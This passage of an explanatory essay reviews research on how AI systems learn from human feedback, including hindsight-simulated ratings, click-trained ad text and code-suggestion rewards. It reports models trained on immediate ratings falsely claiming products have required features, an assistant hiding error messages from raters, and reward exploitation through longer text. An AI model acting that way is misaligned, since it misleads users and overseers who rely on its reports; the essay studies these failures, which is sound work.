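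The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from adding 20 to 40 per cent label noise to the training data, or from removing 50 to 95 per cent of the data. For comments, switching from feature labels to verdicts raised a small model's accuracy by 5.5 per cent, while using a larger model with the feature labels raised accuracy by 2.1 per cent. However, results for comments varied a good deal between training runs, and the gap was not significant in every test.

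The classifiers were not given the rule, so they could pick up the labellers' knowledge of it only from the labels. They picked up some of it, as shown by the different boundaries the two kinds of classifier set between acceptable and forbidden items. But this is much less than learning the purpose. If the school began to allow fried food on Fridays, a classifier that is given only a photograph of the meal would still reject it.

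The standard of accuracy also favoured the verdict labels. Wherever the two groups disagreed, a classifier that perfectly reproduced the feature labels would count as wrong. Balagopalan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that such systems are meant to automate human verdicts. They did not separately measure whether the more lenient verdicts led to healthier school meals or safer apartment buildings.

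### The cost of a wrong verdict

The researchers suggest that people weigh mistakes differently when they give a verdict. Wrongly calling a skirt short misdescribes a photograph, but wrongly finding a violation may harm the wearer. Labellers asked for a verdict may therefore give the wearer the benefit of the doubt in close cases.

Suppose a labeller thinks there is a probability p that an outfit really breaks the rule. Let F be the cost of a false finding and M the cost of missing a real violation. She minimises the expected cost by finding a violation only when p × M is greater than (1 - p) × F, which means when

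p > F/(F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false finding is three times as bad as a miss, it rises to 0.75. A labeller who puts the probability at 0.6 would then report a short skirt when asked about features but find no violation when asked for a verdict.

The gap's direction and its concentration among contentious items fit this explanation, but the data do not establish it. The experiment never varied the consequences of a mistake, and Balagopalan told MIT News that the team "didn't explicitly test why this happens". The pattern across settings also fits the explanation rather poorly. A wrong verdict on clothing or a comment directly affects a person, yet those gaps were small, while the gap for plates of food was among the largest. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because some features may be vaguer than others.

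Verdict labellers may instead have considered what the rule was for. Someone who knows that a school wants healthy lunches might pass a slightly sugary meal that includes plenty of fruit. The labels would then reflect knowledge of the rule's purpose, not just reluctance to accuse anyone. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the rule the same and changing the penalty from a friendly reminder to a fine. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told language models acting as judges what their verdicts would lead to. The models became slightly more lenient on average, even in a condition where the researchers had expected them to become stricter.

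### Putting the use into the guidelines

A developer who knows how labels will be used can also write that knowledge into detailed instructions, so that the labellers don't need it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this the prescriptive paradigm. The developer asks every labeller to apply a single standard, which suits a social media company that needs a model to enforce its content policy. In the paper's descriptive paradigm, labellers give their own opinions, which suits a researcher who wants to know how views of hate speech differ.

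Sixty crowd workers, randomly assigned to three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The posts were hard cases on which earlier labellers had split two to one. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second received detailed guidelines and said whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition.

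Average agreement was 73.9 per cent in the opinion group, 93.7 per cent in the group with full guidelines, and 72.5 per cent in the group with the short definition. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15 respectively. Asking people about criteria therefore raised agreement only when the criteria were detailed. High agreement shows that people applied the guidelines consistently, but they could also have agreed on a standard that served the company badly.

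Balagopalan and colleagues regard both paradigms as descriptive in their own sense, because labellers assess whether a post is hateful, not whether it violates a content policy. The distinction is small, since a labeller who checks a post against a platform's criteria has nearly decided whether it violates the policy. But Röttger and colleagues did not tell their labellers what would happen to the posts. Their method passes on the guideline writer's knowledge of how the labels will be used, and leaves anything the writer forgets to each labeller's judgement.

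Even a clear instruction may not control what raters reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews evidence that people asked about the accuracy of language-model replies overrate how factual assertive ones are. It also notes that reward models and model judges tend to favour longer replies.

### From verdicts to comparisons

Unlike the rule experiment, preference training usually relies on comparisons, which reflect only the difference between two outputs. If knowing the use makes a lawyer stricter about both summaries by the same amount, she will still choose the same one. For the same reason, comparisons would not show a general increase in leniency, which could account for much of the gap between the two groups of labellers. Knowing the use affects her choice only if it changes her judgment of one summary more than the other, as when she values a paragraph number that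 only summary A provides.

The labellers were also crowd workers applying invented rules, and the features were chosen to require no specialist knowledge. The researchers told MIT News that they wanted to repeat the study with experts such as doctors or lawyers. Experts might show a larger gap, because they know more about the consequences of a verdict, or a smaller one, because they already have those consequences in mind when they report features.

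Instructions can also change people's comparisons. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short drives in a simple computer game. One drive might have earned more points so far, while the other showed better decisions. People trained to judge by one of these standards followed it closely. Changing only the wording of the question also changed people's choices, though the effect was significant only for some standards and settings. When trained participants had to apply a standard in a new game, one of the standards no longer had any effect, possibly because the task was too tiring.

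*Contextualized Evaluations* gave raters of language-model replies added context about the user, which affected model raters more than human ones. When the replies had been written without that context, adding it reversed the model raters' overall preference in all three pairs of systems, though one pair had been almost tied. It reversed none of the human raters' overall preferences, and the rise in agreement among them was statistically significant in only one of six tests. With the context, both kinds of rater less often justified their choices by style, length or other surface qualities. As in the rule experiment, the human raters' task changed along with their information, because they had to check both replies against each fact about the user before choosing.

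Model judges often change their verdicts when the rule changes. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) replaced a strict safety rule with a more lenient one, and four judges reversed between 32 and 71 per cent of their verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. Ambiguous cases changed more often than clear ones. Background information has a less reliable effect. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), giving judges an explanation of the user's request improved their accuracy on one dataset but had no significant effect on another.

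Raters can be told how an output will be used without being told how their judgement of it will be used. The lawyer may know that a summary will go to court but not that her choice will train a model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can have: extending the developer's judgement to new cases, providing evidence about some fact or about a community's views, and exercising authority over how the system should behave. The wording of a question can suggest one of these roles. Asking which output best fits company policy invites raters to answer as the developer would, while asking whether a system should be able to produce an output invites them to decide for themselves.

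The lawyer's judgement is useful mainly as evidence of what works in court. If she thinks she is setting policy for an AI system, she may choose the summary she wants such systems to write, even if another would serve her better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed their answers would shape a learning system, and sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm they favoured.

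## Shoppers who rate advice after seeing the outcome

A trial lawyer who compares two summaries before a hearing has to predict which one will serve her better in court. After the hearing she knows which references the judge accepted, and she may change her mind. Developers mostly collect judgements made before the outcome is known. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what a model learns from judgements made afterwards, using a chatbot that advises customers of an online shop. In its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what the customer does with the advice and how the purchase turns out. The rater then judges the advice knowing the simulated result.

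### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and cannot see the specifications. Let z be her state of mind after talking to the chatbot, including what she now believes about the televisions. Let s be the facts about them, and EU(s, z) the benefit she can expect if the facts are s and she acts on z. Liang and colleagues define two ways of valuing the conversation:

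Foresight value = sum over s of b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

Hindsight value = sum over s of P(s | w) × EU(s, z)

The foresight value uses b(s | z), the probability the customer assigns to the facts s after the conversation. The hindsight value uses P(s | w), the probability a simulator assigns to s based on its own information w, which need not include the conversation.

Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution. Buying a suitable one is worth +1 to her, buying an unsuitable one -1, and buying nothing 0. The shop has no 8K televisions, but the chatbot claims that one model is 8K. She is 90 per cent sure that this is true and buys it, so her foresight value is 0.9 - 0.1, or 0.8. If a simulator gives the claim a 5 per cent chance of being true, the hindsight value is 0.05 - 0.95, or -0.9. If the chatbot had admitted that nothing suited her, she would have bought nothing, and both values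 would be 0. The false claim therefore scores higher than the honest answer in an immediate rating but lower in a hindsight rating.

The foresight and hindsight values differ because the foresight value depends on the customer's belief, which the chatbot can change. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by finding her a better television or by making her more optimistic about the one she gets. When the shop has nothing better, it can only make her more optimistic. Her belief also affects the hindsight value by determining what she buys, but it cannot change how the purchase turns out. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that people who compare unfinished courses of events imagine a likely future for each, and that imagining a gloomier future can reverse their preference.

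Some consequences take a long time to appear. If each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, a rater who sees N steps beyond the conversation can misjudge the difference between two outputs by at most γ^(N+1)/(1-γ) times the range of possible benefits per step. If γ is 0.9 and the range is 1, the limit is 9 for a rater who sees no later steps, about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. This limit accounts only for consequences the rater has not yet seen, not for mistakes in the ones a simulator shows her.

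### The shop

Each scenario offers three products from one of ten categories, such as televisions or refrigerators. Each product has a price and eight features, and the shop's data lists each feature as present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot has this data, but the customer sees at most the prices. She needs one particular feature, and in some scenarios she also wants the lowest price.

Liang and colleagues measure what they call true utility. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and -1 if she buys a product without the feature she needs. If the product has the feature, true utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. For example, a customer who pays $1,860 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $1,438 gets 0.77.

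Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, simulated the customer, the outcome and the rater. It compared conversations with the chatbots of two shops and chose the shop with the more satisfactory service. For ordinary training, it chose without information about the outcome. For hindsight training, it first received either partial hindsight, such as whether the product it had bought met its requirement, or oracle hindsight, which also covered the products it had not bought. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each of three similar tasks, which were shopping, recommending restaurants and advising on online courses. For each task, they used 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. They tested the chatbots on 1,200 further scenarios.

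A model's idea of customer satisfaction might differ from a person's, so the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. In all ten, the majority preferred the same shop as Llama-3.1-70B, and the model's purchases matched people's 95 per cent of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the agreement gives some reason to trust the simulated ratings in a task this simple.

The chatbots were the much smaller Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. After ordinary training with a reward model and reinforcement learning, Llama-2-7B received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from -1 to 1, but its customers' true utility averaged -0.71, so they would have done better to buy nothing. Training with partial hindsight gave an average rating of 0.41 and a true utility of 0.18. Direct preference optimisation on immediate ratings did somewhat less damage than the ordinary training, with a true utility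 of -0.51. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern.

### A false claim of 8K resolution

In one test conversation, the customer needed 8K resolution, and none of the three televisions had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings replied that options A and C met the requirement, while the one trained with partial hindsight replied that none did.

The training comparisons explain how this could happen. Suppose one shop's chatbot falsely claims that option A is 8K, and another's admits that it has nothing suitable. A customer who rates the conversations immediately will prefer the first shop, because it seems to have the television she wants. Training then makes such false claims more common. If she instead rates them after seeing the outcome, she knows that the option A she bought from the first shop is not 8K, and that she bought nothing from the second. She now prefers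 the second shop, so the same pair of conversations trains the reward model to score the honest reply higher.

The chatbot may still have represented the facts correctly when it made false claims. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined models from the same shop before and after ordinary training. When the data stated that a product lacked the required feature, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had it 11.8 per cent of the time before training and 67.9 per cent after. When the data left the feature unspecified, the rate rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent. The study also tested the model on the facts with multiple-choice questions, using the probability it gave to each answer as a measure of its belief. These beliefs changed much less than the model's claims to customers, so ordinary training had weakened the link between the two.

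This measure shows that the model could still retrieve the fact when asked, but not that it used the fact when giving advice. Even so, ignorance of the products is a poor explanation for most of the false claims, which resemble the paragraph number made up for lawyers who had no time to check it.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Both were trained by direct preference optimisation, one with immediate ratings and the other with partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The regret rate is the share who returned it.

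| Measure | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. The later differences in rating, utility and regret were all statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Immediate ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot correlated with true utility, so customers could tell to some extent whether it had helped them. Immediate ratings of the other chatbot had no significant correlation with true utility.

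These results are good evidence that simulated ratings can train a chatbot that serves real people better, at least in this shop. The study covered only ten scenarios, with replies that the researchers had generated in advance, so it sampled less of the chatbots' behaviour than the number of participants suggests. The hindsight-trained chatbot did consistently better across those scenarios, which makes a chance result less likely. But the study did not include the original Llama-3-8B, so the human ratings cannot separate the benefit of hindsight training from the harm of ordinary training.

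Participants did not spend any money or live with a disappointing television. Those who decided not to buy received no new information before their second rating. If a chatbot wrongly told a customer that no product suited her, she would miss a good purchase but have no reason to lower her rating.

### Transfer to other tasks

The researchers also gave the shop's chatbots general tests without training them further. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, the hindsight-trained model chose the true answer more often than the one trained on immediate ratings. TrustLLM, a broader benchmark, gave these results for Llama-3-8B:

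| TrustLLM measure | Before training | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on tests of made-up content (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Shift in answers when the user's preference changes (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| Refusal to answer questions about private data (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Disclosure of private email addresses (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

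Accuracy improved mostly in question answering and summarising, and by only 0.01 or 0.02 in dialogue and multiple-choice tests. Still, some of what the model learned applied beyond advice on televisions and refrigerators. The privacy results are harder to explain by increased honesty, since no shopper had rewarded the chatbot for protecting an email address. Hindsight training may have made the model more cautious in general, including about asserting things it had not been told.

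Raters approve of that kind of caution. A model could do better on all these tests by learning to state only what its data support and to admit gaps, without representing what a customer does with advice. Every customer in training wanted a suitable product, preferably a cheap one. A reviewer looking for the worst television in the shop would need the same facts but the opposite recommendation. Neither TruthfulQA nor TrustLLM tests a change of use like that, so neither can show that the model learned the purpose of the advice.

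One of the researchers' examples comes closer to such a test, and the hindsight-trained model fails it. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them and cost $950, and option B had them and cost $770. Option C cost $584, but the data did not show whether it had them. The chatbot replied that A was the only option that met the requirement. The customer bought A, for a true utility of 0.81. Under partial hindsight, she learns that the racks are adjustable but never hears about B, so she has no reason to complain. A chatbot that served her purpose would have recommended B, which was in its data. The reply may simply be a mistake, since this is a single conversation with a seven-billion-parameter model, but Liang and colleagues accept that partial hindsight can encourage a chatbot to conceal prices.

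### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed a general version of the dishwasher customer's problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their analysis, raters know what they want but see only part of what the model did. They form beliefs about the rest and choose whichever course of events they think is better. Training on these choices rewards the model for how good the events look to the raters. If the customer assumes that she bought the cheapest suitable dishwasher, she values the advice at 1.0 when it is worth 0.81.

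For any course of events,

apparent worth = true worth + overestimate - underestimate

where at least one of the two errors is zero. Suppose preference training produces a model that looks better on average than the truly best model but is worse. The last two terms must then add more to its average than they add to the best model's. So it must cause larger overestimates, smaller underestimates, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation, because the model gains by looking better than it is. They call the second overjustification, because the model gives up some true worth to keep raters from underrating it. Their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same events always look the same to the rater. It also applies to direct preference optimisation.

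In their examples, an assistant installs software while the rater reads a log. The assistant can hide error messages, but a log without them could also mean that it never attempted the installation. Suppose a visible failure is worth -5, a hidden one -6 because the user must still discover it, and no attempt 0. A rater who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the assistant hid a failure values a clean log at -0.6. She therefore prefers it to a log that shows the error, although hiding the error is worse. If the rater is instead too suspicious and doubts that a silent installation succeeded, the assistant learns to print long reports that she would rather not read.

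A rater who knew exactly how the model behaves, and reasoned perfectly, would judge the value of its advice correctly on average. For example, a shopper who knew that a chatbot claims 8K resolution for every television would ignore the claim. Real raters rarely know this much. People who click a thumbs-up in ChatGPT may not have seen the web pages the answer was based on.

A developer who knows what raters believe when they see each log can include those beliefs in the formula that links scores to choices. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated tests. The corrected training found the best behaviour in three of them and ordinary training in none, though the researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck. The correction cannot recover information missing from the ratings. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed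 errors, so the ratings give only an average value for the two cases. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the theory of such belief models further.

Liang and colleagues treat wrong predictions as a separate problem from Lang's, because Lang's raters judge the interaction itself and not what a person later does as a result. Both problems occur in the shop, though. Simulating the outcome shows the customer one thing she would otherwise have to predict, but she still sees only the product she bought, whereas oracle hindsight would also show her option B.

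### When the simulator is wrong

Simulated outcomes may be false, but Liang and colleagues claim that hindsight helps even when the trained model simulates the outcomes itself, because the simulator's errors do not depend on what the chatbot tells the customer. They tested this by replacing the simulator, Llama-3.1-70B, with Llama-2-7B, the chatbot's own model. With reinforcement learning, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the -0.71 from immediate ratings. The less accurate simulator was therefore good enough for a fairly easy question, whether a product has a particular feature.

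Whether training rewards a false claim depends on how often the simulator is wrong. Suppose it wrongly reports a television without 8K resolution as suitable with probability e, and the rater gives +1 for a suitable purchase, -1 for an unsuitable one and 0 for none. A false claim that leads to a purchase scores e - (1 - e), or 2e - 1, on average. At an error rate of 0.2 that is -0.6, so an honest answer that leads to no purchase still scores higher, at 0. Now suppose the simulator's prompt includes the conversation and the simulator tends to treat what was said there as true, so that the false claim raises the error rate to 0.7. The claim then scores 0.4, and training rewards it again. A developer can keep the errors independent of the claim by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

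Besides being independent, the simulator must be accurate enough to rank the customer's options correctly, especially the ones a chatbot could learn to recommend. If the simulator wrongly treated every television of unspecified resolution as 8K, the chatbot could not make the error worse, but it would have a strong incentive to exploit it, because sending customers to those televisions would earn high ratings.

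Preference training can also damage a simulator that starts out accurate. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) started with a language model that predicted the results of physical pushes. Its hazard probabilities were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points. Further training on a truthful judge's comparisons moved 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the situations described. Training on the outcomes themselves kept that figure at or below 1.4 points. A developer who wants a model to both advise and simulate would be safer running the simulations on a copy without preference training.

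In some tasks the simulator has to read the output. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains a model to propose AI experiments and rewards it using another model's predictions of how much each experiment would achieve. Because the predictor reads each proposal, a persuasive description might raise the predicted gain. Basing the predictions on records of real experiments should limit this. But the method also adds predicted results to the past results that the proposing model learns from, which could spread an error to later proposals.

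### Outcomes that arrive later

Waiting for real outcomes avoids these errors. It differs from training on clicks or purchases, which record what people did with an output rather than how it turned out for them. *Hindsight Preference Optimization for Financial Time Series Advisory* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used share prices as the outcome. A model with four billion parameters was given a chart of 20 trading days and generated advice for the next week, including possible price movements, reasons and risks. A judge model, given that week's actual prices, ranked several pieces of advice, and the adviser was trained on the best and worst with direct preference optimisation. The prices had already been recorded, so the advice could not affect them.

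Excluding weeks when prices moved by less than 1 per cent, the trained model predicted the direction of prices correctly 57.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50.7 per cent before any training and 51.9 per cent for a model with 235 billion parameters. Prices rose in 68.1 per cent of the weeks counted, so always predicting a rise would have scored better. When the trained model predicted a rise, it was right 68.0 per cent of the time, no better than if it had picked weeks at random. It had apparently learned to predict rises more often without learning to recognise when they were coming.

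A judge model that also knew the outcomes preferred the smaller model's advice to the larger model's 56.8 per cent of the time, but no financial expert checked either the training rankings or the final ones. Cui and colleagues hoped that hindsight would let the judge distinguish sound analysis from lucky guesses, but one week of prices provides little evidence for doing so. In the shop, a product's features determined whether the advice was good, whereas a sensible investment can lose money. The lawyer has the same difficulty if she rates a summary after losing a case she would have lost with any summary.

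*Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model on whether predicted events happened instead of on ratings. It reports substantial gains in accuracy and calibration, meaning how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. This suits forecasts, which are useful mostly for being right. Advice also has to lead someone to act well, and a model may identify a delayed consequence without adjusting its advice to account for it.

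*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes a simulation in which models managed a produce wholesaler for 90 days. In some runs, customers who received short deliveries reduced their orders weeks later. Across 323 such runs by nine leading models, the model linked the falling orders to its own short deliveries in 69. It protected all its customers from further shortages within three mornings of noting the link in only 12 of those 69.

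Bansal and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, by having it continue from points in other models' recorded runs. On a business it had never managed, the trained model went back on decisions to protect customers 1.0 times per run instead of 5.8, and the share of runs that lost more than $10,000 fell from 25 to 8 per cent. Its recognition that empty shelves hide lost demand hardly changed (85.6 per cent compared with 84.7). Practice with consequences therefore mainly changed the model's actions, much as ordinary training in the shop had changed the chatbot's claims more than its beliefs. Profit rose by an average of $1,489, but the standard error of $1,133 was too large to show that the business was better off. The model now kept its promises to customers, but it still ordered too little stock early on and had to buy expensive emergency supplies to fulfil them.

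## Advertisement clicks and accepted code suggestions as preferences

A Facebook user who taps an advertisement for a bookshop only wants to see the books, whereas a shopper who rates a chatbot's advice knows that she is giving a rating. Meta can still treat the tap as a judgement of the advertisement's text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that Meta trained on such clicks to rewrite advertisements. The method, reinforcement learning with performance feedback, uses a reward model as ordinary preference training does, but trains it on records of which texts attracted more clicks instead of on raters' choices.

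AdLlama works inside the tool businesses use to create their advertisements. An advertiser types a text, such as an invitation to spend the weekend with a new book, and the model suggests variations. She can use, edit or ignore them, and can run as many as five versions. In Plato's terms she is the user, like the horseman, because she needs the text to sell books. The person who reads the advertisement is more like the horse, which teaches the rider a good deal about a bit by how it responds but doesn't know the purpose of the journey.

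### Pairs that differ only in their text

An advertisement's click rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of times Meta showed it. It depends on the picture, audience and kind of business as well as the wording. To isolate the wording, Jiang and colleagues used records from an older Meta tool, in which advertisers tried several of their own texts with the same picture, title and target audience. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Meta had shown at least 2,000 times. They then formed about seven million pairs and labelled the text with the higher click rate in each as the preferred one. The tool tends to show whichever text is doing best more often, so the two texts in a pair may not have reached exactly the same readers.

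The researchers also tried training a reward model to predict each text's click rate directly, but it was worse at ordering similar texts. This may be because a model can predict click rates well without learning anything about wording. Suppose a bookshop's two texts have click rates of 4.0 and 4.4 per cent, and an estate agent's have 1.0 and 1.2 per cent. A model that recognises only the kind of business can predict 4.2 for both bookshop texts and 1.1 for both of the estate agent's, and its squared error will be 99 per cent lower than if it predicted the overall average for all four. A model trained on pairs can reduce its error only by finding differences between texts for the same advertisement, because whatever the two texts share cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula.

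This cancelling seems to matter more than the use of comparisons as such. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on headlines that the news site Upworthy had tested on randomly assigned readers. One version learned from each headline's share of the clicks within a test and picked the more-clicked headline in 86.5 per cent of new pairs. Another learned from raw view and click counts, with a separate term for each article's general appeal, and scored 87.4 per cent. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

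AdLlama's reward model was right about only 57 per cent of new pairs, compared with 72.4 per cent for InstructGPT's reward model on its labellers' choices. Chance in the click records probably explains part of this. If two texts have true click rates of 3.1 and 3.3 per cent and Meta shows each 2,000 times, the better text will get more clicks only about 64 per cent of the time. Jung and An avoided most of this noise by testing on pairs with a statistically significant difference, so their higher accuracy is not directly comparable.

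Random errors in the labels tend to cancel over millions of pairs. Systematic errors are more dangerous, because reinforcement learning can train the model to exploit them. AdLlama tended to write texts that were too long, so the researchers subtracted a penalty proportional to length from the reward. If 40 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) raise the score by 0.3 and each token costs 0.01, the longer text scores 0.1 lower overall. Even with this penalty, long training kept raising the reward model's scores while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers therefore chose a version from earlier in the training, using a second reward model trained on different data. They also used a small set of human preference judgements to make this choice, although clicks had replaced raters for nearly all of the training signal.

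People also influence click rates differently from how they influence ratings. Suppose 30 readers in 1,000 click on text A and 33 in another 1,000 click on text B, so B is recorded as the preferred text. If Meta had shown both texts to everyone and asked which was better, most people might have chosen A because B sounds pushy. People who would click on neither advertisement don't affect which text has the higher click rate, even if one of the texts annoys them a lot.

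### The ten-week trial

Meta tested AdLlama from February to April 2024 on 34,849 advertisers in the United States. It randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or a model trained to imitate curated examples. Both models started from the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. A larger language model wrote some of the examples and contractors wrote others. Both rewrote existing advertisements, following instructions such as "make actionable" and "pose as a question".

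Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7 per cent higher click rate (p = 0.0296), about 3.3 per cent compared with 3.1. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval for this increase from under 1 per cent to about 13 per cent, so the trial gives reasonable evidence of a benefit but not of its size. These advertisers also created 18.5 per cent more variations, about 19.9 each instead of 16.8, but practically the same number of advertisements. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked AdLlama's suggestions better. The extra variations may themselves have raised the click rate by giving Meta's system more texts to choose from.

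The trial thus compared a model trained on readers' judgments with one trained on producers' examples, and the first performed better. But the two models were also trained by different methods. A full comparison would need four models, one for each combination of data source and training method.

| Training method | Signal from producers | Signal from readers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The comparison model | A model that imitates the most-clicked texts |
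| Reward model and reinforcement learning | A model trained on copywriters' comparisons | AdLlama |

Meta tested only the comparison model and AdLlama, so the results don't show whether AdLlama's gains came from the clicks or from reinforcement learning. Testing a model trained with reinforcement learning on copywriters' comparisons would have shown whether AdLlama's gains were possible without clicks, and testing one trained to imitate the most-clicked texts would have shown whether they were possible without reinforcement learning. AdLlama had also received more training, because it started as the comparison model and then learned from clicks.

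The trial also does not compare clicks with the judgements of expert raters. A bookseller who has run advertisements for years may know which promises attract buyers and which attract people who leave at once. Nobody with that kind of experience compared texts for either model, so we don't know whether training on such a person's judgements would have produced a better or worse model than AdLlama.

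Jung and An come closer to comparing clicks with opinions, though the opinions came from language models. Without training on clicks, their eight-billion-parameter model chose the more-clicked headline 53.7 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model, did so 72.1 per cent of the time. The smaller model favoured headlines that asked a question, although questions lowered clicks. "Pose as a question" was also one of the instructions used to produce the examples for Meta's comparison model. Results for headlines may not apply to advertisements, but the common copywriting advice to ask a question may have been wrong about what makes readers click.

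### Purchases after the click

Most advertisers want sales, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the click rate is a proxy for the purchase rate. They used clicks because purchases are too rare to measure reliably. If 3 per cent of people click and 2 per cent of those buy something, 2,000 views produce 60 clicks but about one purchase.

The proxy fails when a text attracts people who won't buy. Suppose 3 per cent of readers click on the bookshop's plain text, and 4 per cent of those who click buy a book. A vaguer text that hints at large discounts gets clicks from 4 per cent of readers, but only 2 per cent of those who click buy a book, because the discounts turn out to be small. For every 10,000 views, the plain text sells 12 books and the vague one sells 8. The reward model still learns to score the vague text higher, because readers click before they see the prices. Like the immediate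 ratings in the online shop, their clicks reflect what they expect to find.

Jiang and colleagues describe the higher click rate as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on their spending. This would follow if the extra clicks led to purchases as often as the others did, but they did not report purchases. The click rate would rise whether AdLlama wrote clearer descriptions that helped interested readers find what they wanted or made more people curious about things they had no wish to buy.

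Purchases would be a better proxy, but harder to predict from the text. When Jung and An extended their experiment to other kinds of behaviour, training on records of the behaviour improved predictions of likes on short videos by 20 percentage points, but no model given only text predicted how long people watched much better than chance. A purchase, like watching to the end, depends heavily on what people find after the text has attracted their interest.

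### When to show a code suggestion

Programmers who accept suggested code know more about how it will be used than people who click on an advertisement, because they are about to put the code into their own program. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on these acceptances. The model predicts and displays a programmer's next edit, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key. The post *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025) describes how the company rewards the model for suggestions that programmers accept and penalises it for those they don't.

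In the post's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability that the programmer will accept, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75 × p - 0.25 × (1 - p) = p - 0.25

The average reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when p, its chance of being accepted, is above 25 per cent. A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance gains 0.15 on average, and one with a 10 per cent chance loses 0.15, so in the second case the model does better by showing nothing. The calculation has the same form as the one for a labeller deciding whether to report a violation. Cursor's real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

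Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning. The method requires data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases each new version to its users and collects their responses before the next update. In 2025, when the model was handling more than 400 million requests a day, this took one and a half to two hours.

Jain reports that the new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and programmers would accept about 303. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed, while rejected ones, in this example, would fall from 700 to 487. Training seems mainly to have removed interruptions, which helps programmers concentrate, but the figures are not evidence that the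 model became better at writing code.

A fixed threshold also can't suit every suggestion. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, studied GitHub Copilot, a similar product, and worked out when showing a suggestion saves the programmer time. Assuming that she spends longer writing the code herself than correcting a suggestion she has accepted, the probability of acceptance must exceed

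(checking time + waiting time) / (writing time after rejecting - editing time after accepting)

Suppose a suggestion appears instantly, and a programmer needs 3 seconds to check it, 8 to correct it if she accepts it, and 20 to write the code herself. Showing her the suggestion saves time on average only if the chance that she accepts it is above 3/12, or 25 per cent. If the code is subtle and takes 6 seconds to check, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. A suggestion with a 30 per cent chance of acceptance would then earn a positive reward under Cursor's simplified rule but slow her down by 2.4 seconds on average. Mozannar and colleagues could not predict these times well from the available data, so they used the probability of acceptance, which was easier to estimate.

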